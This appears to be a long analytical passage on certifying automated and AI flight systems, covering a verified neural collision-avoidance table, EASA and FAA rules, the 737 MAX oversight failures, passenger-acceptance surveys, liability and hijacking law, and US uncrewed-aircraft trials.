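One published design for collision avoidance comes with a guarantee. The next generation of airliner collision-avoidance equipment looks up its advice in a table that lists the best action for each combination of positions and speeds. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space, but a network that gets one entry wrong might tell a pilot to climb into the other aircraft.

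In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a remedy on simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

1. They trained a set of small networks on every entry in the table. Memorising the examples would normally be a fault, but here it was the aim.
2. They ran the networks on every entry again and compared the answers with the table.
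3. They stored each entry that the networks got wrong in a list of exceptions.
4. In use, a checker looks in the list first. If it finds the situation there, it gives the stored answer, and otherwise it asks the network.

The networks for turns matched 99.65% of about 2.2 million table entries, and those for climbs and descents matched 97.77% of about 36 million. With the exceptions added, both systems match the table on every entry. They take up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively, so both would fit on current equipment. Each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop workstation, but the researchers did not run the systems on aircraft hardware.

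The guarantee holds only for the exact situations in the table. Real encounters fall between these situations, and the system rounds each one to the nearest. The table for turns has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so an aircraft three nautical miles away could be about 1,400 feet to one side of where the system places it. Another team used an earlier version of the method to prove agreement across whole ranges of situations, but only for a small part of the problem.

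The simplified table for turns also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots). The full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots and would need roughly 10,000 times as many entries for each network, so Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for real equipment.

The method works because engineers already had a complete table of right answers, which the network only compresses. No such table exists for a camera, since even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has more possible versions than anyone could list. The approach could help with collision avoidance, and perhaps with other functions that engineers can calculate in advance, but it is of little use for the runway-recognition software that Airbus tested.

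### The rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The rules set out general specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gives the end of 2027 as the date for the whole rulemaking task.

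The proposal leaves out advanced automation, which both routes would eventually need. EASA addresses it in a concept paper released in June 2026, which was open for comment until 12 August. A concept paper is guidance for discussion and does not approve anything, though EASA has based conditions for individual projects on earlier ones.

The industry's own standard is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) has worked on it since 2019 under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gives June 2026 as the target date. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. By late 2026 the target had slipped to 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, and the companion reports with worked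 examples were due by mid-2027.

Even once published, the first edition will leave out cybersecurity and human factors, and will cover only networks with fixed weights, trained on labelled examples, up to level C, which corresponds to major failures. EASA has set much the same limit for its first approvals. There is therefore no agreed method for certifying a neural network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, such as one that lands an airliner by camera with nobody monitoring it.

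The FAA has no equivalent set of AI rules. It handles each project through an "issue paper", a document in which the agency and the applicant agree what evidence is sufficient, and it prefers to start with functions that matter little to safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. A small neural network suggests a fuel-efficient cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to use it. Collins had to document the network's operating domain, training data and test results, even though the network was only a small part of a larger system.

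The American approach produces evidence from real products sooner, while the European approach tells makers earlier what they will have to show. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA set no dates, whereas EASA's timeline put fully autonomous airliners at around 2050. AVweb's *FAA, EASA to Streamline Advanced Aviation* (2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in 2026 to bring their approval methods for new technology closer together.

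The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, takes a stricter line. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks, including ones that give better advice than the software they replace. Requiring that somebody can check each output, as in the collision-avoidance design, would be more workable.

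None of this prevents regulators from approving automation that does not learn. The FAA approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, and Reliable Robotics is seeking certification under existing rules for small aeroplanes. Makers therefore have a good reason to use conventional software where it can do the job.

### What each route asks a certifier to check

| Item | One function automated, pilots aboard | Remote pilot | Nobody able to intervene |
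|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard equipment | That function, its limits and how it hands back control | Everything the aircraft needs to fly and land after a lost link | Every function, in all conditions it could meet |
| Command link | None | Performance, security and the provider's contract | Only if the aircraft accepts new routes |
| Ground station | None | Controls, displays, software, power and handovers | Only if it can send new routes |
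| Human task | Noticing a failure and taking over in the cockpit | The same from the ground, perhaps for several aircraft | None in flight |

Automating one function gives auditors the least to check. The maker adds one automated function to an aircraft that regulators have already approved, and an auditor can study that function alone. Remote piloting gives auditors the most to check, because a fault in any of the four items can cause an accident. At Nogales, the pilot's console froze, and the Predator crashed after the pilot switched to a second console whose lever was set to cut off the fuel. An auditor who examined only the aircraft would have missed both problems.

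Most of the extra items are conventional engineering, such as radios, power supplies and displays, which certifiers know how to assess. The human task is harder to assess because engineers can't look up a person's failure rate. To be 95% confident that supervisors respond too late in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a late response. Each emergency would have to be a surprise, which is difficult to arrange because supervisors expect more after the first one.

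The list is shorter again in the third column because there is no human task, but the onboard equipment then has to meet the full target alone. Any of that equipment that learns from data is also subject to the limit at level C.

### Rereading rules that mention a pilot

Many design rules assume that a pilot is aboard. One way to apply them to an uncrewed aircraft is to identify the hazard each rule was meant to prevent. ASTM's *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (2025) does this for the American rules on small aeroplanes. About 40% of the requirements that mention a pilot or crew concern information and controls, and more than a fifth concern how the aircraft handles.

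| The rule as written | The hazard behind it | How an uncrewed aircraft could comply |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot of average skill must be able to get the stated performance | The manual promises more than the aircraft delivers | The maker shows by simulation and flight tests that the automation repeats the performance across all approved conditions |
| The crew must have the information and controls they need for their duties | Somebody has a duty and no means of doing it | The rule applies to the ground station, or lapses if no person has that duty |
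| The linkages must withstand the pilot's control forces | A part breaks under load | The parts must withstand the forces that the automation applies |
| The cockpit must have a fire extinguisher | A fire spreads | An empty aircraft needs sensors and an automatic way to fight the fire |

The approach is sensible, since moving the pilot to the ground does not change how strong a wing has to be. It also lets makers convert an approved aircraft without proving its basic flying qualities again. The contributors conclude that the existing rules are sufficient, but most of them work for companies that want such approvals, including Reliable Robotics, Wisk, Joby and Northrop Grumman.

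Searching the rules for the word "pilot" finds only written duties. No rule requires pilots to notice an odd smell or feel that the brakes are weaker than yesterday, because rule-makers could assume they would. Certifiers should therefore also look for what crews do that no rule mentions, and reports of past incidents are a good place to look.

The ASTM paper covers only aircraft design. Operating rules, such as the American requirement that whoever operates an aircraft watch for and avoid other traffic, are separate. A remotely piloted flight may therefore fall under two certificates, even though its safety depends on how the parts work together. The paper suggests that an aircraft's certificate could limit it to ground stations that meet stated requirements, which would let a certifier examine the aircraft and station together.

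### The 737 MAX and delegated checking

Aircraft manufacturers do most of the testing and analysis, and in the United States they also do much of the checking. The FAA authorises some of their employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, because it could not check every part itself and the manufacturers' engineers usually know the design better.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Its large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down again each time the crew corrected it, until the aircraft hit the sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines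 flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The hazard assessment had several weaknesses that any auditor of an automated function should look for.

- Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, on the assumption that pilots would correct it within seconds. That grade allowed the software to rely on one sensor.
- The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The tests therefore showed how pilots handled an easier emergency than the real one.
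- During development, Boeing made MCAS able to move the tail about four times as far and let it act at lower speeds. Several FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed.
- Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The company admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the system.

About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who had authority to act for the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The failure lay in who saw which document and when. An FAA engineer who had examined MCAS in its final form could probably have found the fault, since it is easy to understand that one bad sensor could repeatedly push the nose down.

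Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about software that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command. The agency may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It also approves the employees who act on its behalf at makers of large aircraft and can fine managers who interfere with them.

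The law did not end delegation, and it could not by itself change how a company works. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reforms still left room for retaliation against those employees. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

A regulator also needs people who understand what they are checking. The FAA reports in its 2024 roadmap that it has hired a chief scientific adviser and several certification specialists for AI, and says it cannot rely on its conventional experience. If makers know far more about neural networks than the regulator does, the regulator will tend to delegate more and have fewer people who can tell when delegating is a mistake.

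### Watching aircraft in service

Regulators base approval on predictions, so they also watch what happens afterwards. Large airliners record hundreds of measurements on each flight, which show what the aircraft did but seldom why. Airlines search these measurements for warning signs such as steep approaches and hard landings. International standards require this monitoring for aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg.

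Confidential reports help explain why mistakes happen. NASA has run a reporting system for the FAA since 1976 and received around two million reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. People report mistakes that the flight recorder did not capture, and they would be less likely to do so if the regulator could punish them.

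Even a serious fault can go incompletely reported. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, and flew on to their destination. Their entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened, including that they had switched off the motor, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

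After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The Ethiopian crash came about three months after the estimate. The FAA's mistake was to rely again on pilots reacting correctly to a danger it had already found through monitoring.

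Automation changes what monitoring can collect. An autopilot can't report unexpected concerns as a pilot can, so engineers have to decide beforehand which events it records. Remote pilots can still write reports, but only about what they saw on their screens. Makers of systems that include neural networks also need to monitor for changes that the training data may not reflect, such as repainted airport markings or new terminals, and the FAA expects them to do so. Each retrained version needs its own assessment, which limits how quickly a maker can send out a correction.

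### What an auditor needs before the next stage

The staged approach assumes that a record of supervised flights can justify reducing supervision. Suppose 200 cargo aircraft each fly 1,000 hours a year for three years with a supervised autopilot and have no dangerous failures. From those 600,000 hours, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in 200,000 hours. That limit is low enough for major failures, but it is five times the one in a million hours that regulators accept for catastrophic failures in the simplest piston aircraft, and 5,000 times the airliner target.

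Counting the layers separately does not solve this problem. Suppose the autopilot made 60 errors in those hours and a monitor caught them all. Sixty successes show only that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of errors. If the autopilot makes one error every 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 5% of them, the combined failure rate is again one in 200,000 hours. But an auditor with access to the software can create errors deliberately. If the monitor catches all of 30,000 artificial errors, it probably misses fewer than one in 10,000, and the combined figure improves to one failure in 100 million hours. This holds only if the artificial errors resemble the real ones, so somebody other than the maker should choose them.

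In its September 2026 paper for regulators, EASA suggests asking what documents, test evidence and audit access an authority needs. For a decision on the next stage, the authority should have at least the following.

- The auditor needs the current hazard assessment and every earlier version. A change like the one to MCAS shows up when someone compares them.
- Any assumption about how quickly a person will respond should come with the tests behind it, including the slowest responses and the alarms that were sounding.
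- The service record should cover all flights, with the hours flown and every intervention or cancelled activation, in enough detail to replay each one.
- The auditor should be able to run the flight software in a simulator and test it on cases that the maker has not seen. For a neural network, this includes test images that were never in the maker's hands.
- On the remote route, the auditor also needs the link provider's outage records and the logs from the ground station, including handovers and alarms. The provider may be a separate company, so the operator's contract has to allow it.
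- Engineers and pilots must be able to speak to the auditor without a manager present.

Trade secrecy is a fair reason for makers to keep some of this out of public reports, but not to withhold it from the auditor. The study of one-pilot cruise could not give credit to equipment whose makers would not describe it.

An auditor also needs the power to delay the next stage. A maker that has promised its customers a date for removing the pilot will press for approval, and the FAA faced the same kind of pressure over the MAX. One safeguard is to agree, before any results come in, on how many hours the supervised stage must last and how many interventions would extend it.

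## Public acceptance and legal responsibility

Even when an auditor is satisfied, an airline can take the pilots out of the cockpit only if enough passengers will still board. It also needs to know who would pay after an accident and who might face prosecution. In surveys, passengers are mostly reluctant to fly without pilots on board, though their answers depend heavily on the question.

### What passengers say they would do

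Researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 people online, most of them in Britain, for *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025). Only 23% said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, and 61% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to do so. When asked about a pilotless aircraft with a better safety record than aircraft flown by people, 78% said they would be likely or highly likely to fly.

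The respondents were not typical travellers. The researchers found them partly through social media, two thirds were men, and 93% were aged 18 to 34. Older people may well be more reluctant.

The 78% also depends on a condition that no airline could meet at the start. Showing that an aircraft type was twice as safe as today's airliners would take about 34 million flights without a fatal accident, twice as many as showing that it was no worse. Cargo flights could supply part of that record, but most passengers would still have to rely on a regulator's judgement or an airline's reputation. When the Kingston researchers asked what would influence acceptance most, 223 people chose a proven safety record, 156 chose cost and 143 chose the airline's reputation.

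Earlier pollsters worded their questions differently. Nusca (2017) reports in *Fortune* on a survey by the bank UBS, and AVweb's *Research* describes one by Matt Vance of Saint Louis University. Petersen (2023), in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?*, covers a poll released by an Australian pilots' association. AirlineRatings' *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* covers an international survey.

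| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Louis University, mid-2010s | 1,506 people, including 355 AVweb readers | An airliner with no pilot in the cockpit | 44% put their chance of agreeing to fly above 50% |
| UBS, 2017 | About 8,000 people | An airliner with no pilot aboard | 54% would refuse to board |
| International online survey, undated | 22,041 adults | Urban transport such as flying taxis | 63% in favour |
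| Australian pilots' association, 2023 | Australian adults | An airliner with one pilot instead of two or more | 89% would feel less safe |

The Australian question is leading, because hardly anyone would say that one pilot feels as safe as two. People who feel less safe may also still be willing to fly. Students at an American aviation college reported in 2023 that consumers were about equally willing to fly with two pilots, with one, and with one assisted by AI. In focus groups on single-pilot airliners, passengers distrusted the technology and worried about the pilot's health, but thought large savings might persuade them.

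The savings from removing pilots may not be that large. UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save airlines $35 billion a year, $31 billion of it on skilled staff, and cut US fares by about a tenth, or $30 on a $300 ticket. About half of the people in the UBS survey would not have bought a cheaper ticket for a pilotless flight.

Trust seems to matter to passengers' acceptance of AI-controlled aircraft. Avi-Go's *Study Finds Trust Is Key Factor in Passenger Acceptance of AI-Controlled Aircraft* summarises a survey of 258 people, in which those who trusted the aircraft more also thought it more useful. This correlation does not show how an airline could create trust.

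### Stated willingness and behaviour

People may do things they tell pollsters they would avoid. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them. That spring Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling more than 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week. The figures are compatible, because 13% of US drivers is about 30 million people, far more than Waymo needed. Driverless metro trains have run in Vancouver since the 1980s and in Paris since 1998, and passengers use them much like any other train.

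Public confidence in driverless taxis and trains may not carry over to airliners, because a taxi or train can usually stop when something goes wrong. An airliner also needs many willing passengers on each flight. If 23% of travellers on a route with ten flights a day would board a pilotless aircraft, they would fill only about two of those flights. A four-seat air taxi can succeed with a much smaller share of the public.

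A crash could undo years of growing confidence. According to research from Kingston, the public tends to forgive human error more readily than machine failure, so an automated aircraft might need to be safer than a piloted one to be equally acceptable.

### Whether a remote pilot reassures people

None of these surveys shows whether passengers would rather have a remote pilot than no pilot. The Kingston researchers use "pilotless" for both, and Nusca uses both "fully automated flight" and "remote-controlled" plane to describe the UBS survey.

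In *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, Ozyurek (2026) surveyed student pilots at one flight school in Michigan about sharing the sky with remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. Each student imagined flying a small Cessna in clear weather while medium and large uncrewed aircraft flew below 18,000 feet, kept apart from other traffic. The uncrewed aircraft were remotely piloted in one version and autonomous in the other. After each version, the students rated seven statements about how safe, confident and willing they would feel.

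Only 52 of the 88 students who responded rated every statement. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions, a result that Ozyurek calls inconclusive. With 52 people rating both versions, the survey would probably have detected a moderate difference but could easily have missed a small one. Everyone also saw the remotely piloted version first, so the order may have affected the answers.

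The study's scenario is a more serious weakness than its sample. Ozyurek chose separate airspace because earlier research had found pilots most willing to fly there, and argues that a subtle difference would show up best in those conditions. They seem more likely to hide a difference, since pilots have little reason to care who controls aircraft that will never come near them.

*Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* (Ryan, 2026) contrasts the result with a 2022 survey by Lakshmi Vempati, Sabrina Woods and Scott Winter, who asked 380 US pilots about air taxis flying among other traffic. Professional pilots were more willing to fly near taxis with a pilot aboard than near taxis monitored remotely. According to Ozyurek, the pilots' written comments were nonetheless fairly open to greater autonomy, largely because the pilots doubted that remote pilots would have the right qualifications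 and experience. Passengers might react differently, because they know less about how remote pilots train.

### The pilot who shares the risk

Many people find it reassuring that the pilot would be in any crash with them. One of 15 professional pilots in the Kingston study wrote that "total removal of the pilot removes the conscience of the flight". Twelve of the 15 opposed taking pilots out of the cockpit altogether.

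Well-known accidents give little support to the idea that pilots take more care when their own lives are at stake. The crew of Air France 447 wanted to live, but they crashed because they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The Germanwings first officer wanted to die, so sharing the risk did not restrain him. Being aboard can even encourage bad decisions, since pilots sometimes continue through bad weather because they want to get home. Air traffic controllers and mechanics do careful work without being on the flight.

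Shared risk is more likely to matter before take-off. A captain who is uneasy about a repair or ice on the wings has a personal reason to refuse the aircraft, even if the airline is pressing for a departure. A remote pilot has only professional reasons to refuse and may be under the same pressure. Airlines could test this by comparing how often remote and onboard pilots refuse aircraft in similar condition. A simulator could not show the effect, because nobody in a simulator is at risk.

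The argument for keeping a pilot aboard is stronger when it is about trust. Passengers who can't inspect the maintenance log or test the software can still see that someone who knows more than they do has chosen to board. That is reasonable evidence that the flight is safe, provided the pilot is well informed and free to refuse. A company could put its own managers on early pilotless flights, but passengers would learn little from that about the thousandth flight. Without a pilot aboard, passengers therefore lose a source of information, even if the aircraft is just as safe.

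### Who would pay

Compensation for passengers would change little under either route. The Montreal Convention of 1999, a treaty on international air travel, makes the airline strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, meaning it must pay whether or not it was at fault. British law also makes an aircraft's owner, or a company that leases it long term, strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Law Commission expects both rules to keep working for remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft.

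An airline is strictly liable for up to a little over $200,000 per passenger. It can avoid paying anything above that by proving that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that somebody else was entirely to blame. With remote piloting, if a pilot's carelessness causes a crash, the airline has to pay in full because its own staff were negligent. With onboard autonomy, if faulty software causes a crash and the airline had maintained the aircraft properly, it might owe only the strict-liability amount, and the passenger's family would have to pursue the manufacturer for the rest.

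Some respondents to the commissioners' consultations thought the ceiling might prove too low, though they mostly saw this as a problem for aviation in general. The commissioners urged the government to raise the matter with ICAO. Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, ask whether the treaty needs amending for autonomous aircraft, a subject that came up at ICAO's most recent assembly.

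Claims against manufacturers are less settled. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product without proof of fault. An aircraft is a product, but it is unclear whether software is one if an operator downloads it separately. The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out proposals that are open for comment until 14 January 2027:

- Software and AI systems would count as products, however the supplier delivers them.
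- In exceptionally difficult cases, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise.
- The law would say more clearly who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, as a large software update might.

The commissioners would keep the existing defences in updated form. One protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The maker of a neural network that failed in conditions missing from its training data might try to use this defence. The European Union has already decided to treat software as a product, under rules that cover products sold from 9 December 2026.

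### Who would be in charge

According to the commissioners' summary, a remote pilot who took on a commander's duties for an air taxi would have to make sure that the aircraft was airworthy, its load within limits and its baggage secure, even though ground staff would do most of the checking. The pilot would also be responsible for the safety briefing and seat belts, and would have to turn away dangerously drunk passengers.

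If the regulator let one remote pilot fly several aircraft, that pilot would have these duties for each of them. The commissioners do not propose a maximum number of aircraft. They would let the UK Civil Aviation Authority decide case by case, and they want the government to consider such flights in its review of insurance.

When nobody can intervene in a flight, there is no pilot to take on a pilot's duties. For passenger flights, the commissioners think too much is unknown for a firm recommendation, but they broadly favour making the operator responsible for the safety of the whole flight. The operator could delegate duties to cabin crew or ground staff. It could also appoint a "flight supervisor" who could not intervene in flight but would carry out duties such as the pre-flight checks.

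Under current rules, operators of autonomous aircraft must assign certain in-flight duties, such as avoiding collisions, that a remote pilot would otherwise have. The commissioners doubt that operators could assign these duties to anyone. For lower-risk operations that the regulator authorises individually, they firmly recommend instead requiring an aircraft that can perform the tasks itself. Whether an operator has met its duty would then depend largely on the evidence that the aircraft works.

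### Cabins without crew

Because an air taxi may have no cabin crew either, the commissioners would require operators to ensure that passengers can contact a crew member at any time during the flight. If that contact ran over the command link, losing the link would cut it off when passengers were most likely to want it, so operators would probably need a separate channel.

A passenger may also threaten the others. British law lets a captain authorise people to restrain someone, and the commissioners would give the remote pilot the same power. Without it, there might be nobody on board with permission to act. If passengers could not reach the remote pilot, they could restrain someone without permission when they reasonably believed it was immediately necessary. Any cabin crew in the same position would have wider powers than they do now.

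These rules would protect people who step in but would not help a passenger alone with an attacker. On a flight of a few minutes, landing at the nearest safe site would probably help more.

Disabled passengers could also lose the help that cabin crew now give. Current rules cover assistance but do not require accessible aircraft design. To encourage such design, the commissioners rely on the regulator's general duty to promote equality, which is weaker than a design requirement.

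### Hijacking without boarding

Britain's offence of hijacking covers only someone aboard an aircraft in flight who takes control by force or threats. A person who hacked into an aircraft's controls or threatened control centre staff would probably be committing other crimes, but not hijacking. The commissioners recommend extending the offence to people outside the aircraft and to taking control "by technological means".

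They would also extend the period that the offence covers, from the start of pre-flight preparation until 24 hours after landing, as in the Beijing Protocol, a 2010 addition to the international treaty on hijacking. Britain has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

Two related changes concern navigation. Deliberately interfering with the signals or data that aircraft need would clearly be an offence if it was likely to endanger them. Setting up an automated system to send dangerous false information would also clearly be an offence, even if the person who set it up had not written the messages.

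The government can accept, change or reject any of these recommendations, although the Law Commission (2026) compared full implementation with doing nothing. An interim response was due within six months of the final report, around 20 November 2026, and a full response is due by May 2027. The government does not appear to have published the interim response by early December.

### Whether clearer blame makes flying safer

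Under remote piloting, one identifiable person is responsible for each flight. The commissioners argue that making one person legally responsible for the pre-flight checks makes duties clearer and flying safer. This is plausible for decisions that the person controls. A remote pilot who must answer for the loading has a reason to question a doubtful weight and the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground. When several people share the duty, a check can be missed because each assumes that someone else has done it.

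The case is weaker when the person is responsible for stepping in at short notice. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the supervisor Uber employed was looking away from the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although US investigators criticised the company for doing too little to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. The supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

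Blame can also hide the causes of an accident. After the Nogales crash, a prosecutor could have looked no further than the skipped checklist, but punishing the pilot would not have fixed the consoles that kept freezing, and it would have discouraged other pilots from reporting their mistakes.

The commissioners favour making the operator responsible when nobody can intervene, which puts the cost on the party that chooses the equipment and can replace it. This may improve safety more than having a person to blame, provided courts and regulators can work out what went wrong in the software. If they cannot, the operator may pay compensation without learning what to change.

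In remote piloting, the operator decides how many aircraft each pilot watches. If a pilot who is busy with one aircraft responds too late to another, the rules could therefore hold the operator responsible instead of the pilot.

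## Which flights and functions to change first

Regulators must choose which changes to permit first. Companies and officials have proposed four starting points: functions that act only in an emergency, small cargo aircraft over thinly populated land, air taxis designed to fly without a pilot, and airliners with a smaller crew during cruise. The choice affects who could be hurt if the equipment is worse than its makers believe, how soon anyone would notice, and how easily operators could reverse the change.

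### Four places to start

| Starting point | Who bears the risk | Evidence for the next stage | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-only functions, such as Autoland | People in an aircraft whose pilot cannot fly it, and anyone near the runway | Very few real uses, but a record of needless activations | Easy, because the pilot can switch the function off |
| Small cargo aircraft over thinly populated land | People on the ground and in other aircraft | Everyday taxiing, landings, lost links and dealings with controllers | Easy if the aircraft still has a cockpit |
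| Air taxis designed without a pilot | Passengers and people below, from the first flight | Many take-offs and landings, mostly on a few short routes | Only by grounding the fleet |
| Airliners with one pilot awake in cruise | Hundreds of people on each flight | Very slow to build up, because accidents are so rare | Easy at first, slow once airlines have trained fewer pilots |

Emergency-only functions put the fewest people at risk, but engineers learn the least from them because they are rarely used. Autoland was first fully used in an emergency five years after its approval. Manufacturers could learn more by running such software on ordinary flights without giving it control, and recording when it would have taken over and which runway it would have chosen. Engineers could then compare those choices with the pilot's, which would test the software's decisions but not its ability to land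 the aircraft.

The argument for cargo aircraft depends on where they fly. Suppose, for illustration, that a crashing aircraft the size of a Cessna Caravan kills everyone on the ground within an area of 1,000 square metres. Over farmland with five people per square kilometre, it would kill an average of one person every 200 crashes. Over a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill an average of three people per crash, or fewer if buildings sheltered them.

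Suppose that piloted Caravans have ten crashes per million hours, each killing the pilot, and that the uncrewed version crashes ten times as often. In two million hours over farmland, the piloted fleet would lose 20 people. The uncrewed fleet would crash 200 times and kill about one person, and engineers would learn a great deal from those crashes.

The location of airports weakens this result, because they tend to be near towns and many accidents happen close to the runway. The calculation also leaves out other aircraft. A collision with an airliner carrying 100 people would kill as many people as 20,000 of these farmland crashes. Detect-and-avoid equipment therefore matters more for cargo flights than one might expect for aircraft with no one on board.

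Reducing the crew of an airliner is the hardest place to start. The European study of one-pilot cruise could not show that the practice was as safe as today's two-pilot flying, and EASA has put the rulemaking on hold. The change would also be slow to reverse. The second seat would stay in the cockpit, but an airline that had hired and trained fewer pilots for five years could not fill it quickly.

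### The American trials

The main US test is the eVTOL (electric vertical takeoff and landing) Integration Pilot Program. It followed a June 2025 executive order and pairs state and local governments with companies that fly real missions before the FAA has certified their aircraft. The government chose eight projects in March 2026. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), these had spread to 28 states by December, with flights on real routes in about a dozen.

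Most of the flights tested new aircraft rather than removing the pilot. In July, two electric aeroplanes made by Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Three manufacturers in the programme are testing automated flight, and Elroy Air made its first uncrewed flights, in Louisiana, in late August. When Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan at Albuquerque in October, the remote pilot sat in Mountain View, California, but a safety pilot was aboard, AIN reports. Joby's Caravan also carried a safety pilot on its coast-to-coast trip.

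Elroy's Chaparral carried medical supplies, spare parts, food and cans of water. Popa interprets this as an attempt to show that the aircraft can do dull work that now takes a helicopter and a pilot. Bristow, the helicopter company that operated the flights, serves energy platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Flying cargo to those platforms would be a sensible first use, since much of the route would cross open water, although the trial took the aircraft over houses in Houma. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) calls the Louisiana flights remotely piloted, while Elroy calls them autonomous, the word Wisk also uses for its supervised air taxi.

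Reliable's plan is closer to the cargo case in the table. Its airline subsidiary intends to fly between Albuquerque, Santa Fe and Durango, Colorado, according to Ryan. Much of the land between them is desert and mountain, although Albuquerque's airport is in a city of more than half a million people. The converted Caravan keeps its cockpit, so the company could put a pilot back if the results were poor, which isn't possible with the Chaparral because it has no cockpit.

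In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026), Duffy says data from the trials will help the FAA "finalize essential regulations". For that purpose, the hours flown and the number of times a person stepped in matter much more than the cargo or the route. The FAA's announcement about the Albuquerque flight did not give its length. The agency may be collecting these figures privately, but outsiders cannot judge the programme without them.

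No passenger has bought a ticket yet. *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that Joby was aiming to fly its first passengers under the programme before the end of 2026. Its air taxi has a pilot, so those flights would test a new kind of aircraft with a conventional crew. No eVTOL had an FAA type certificate by December, and the industry's forecasts for the first commercial service had slipped from 2023 to 2024, then 2025, then 2026. Given these delays, regulators should also be cautious about the companies' dates for removing the pilot.

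### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Small drones have made more progress on the cargo route than Caravans have. The FAA calls its work on them "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and it has run trials since 2017. The latest trials, a second phase of a programme called BEYOND, will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026).

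US operators still need individual permission to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight. A proposed rule known as Part 108 would make such flights routine for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) at or below 400 feet. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and still had it on 3 December.

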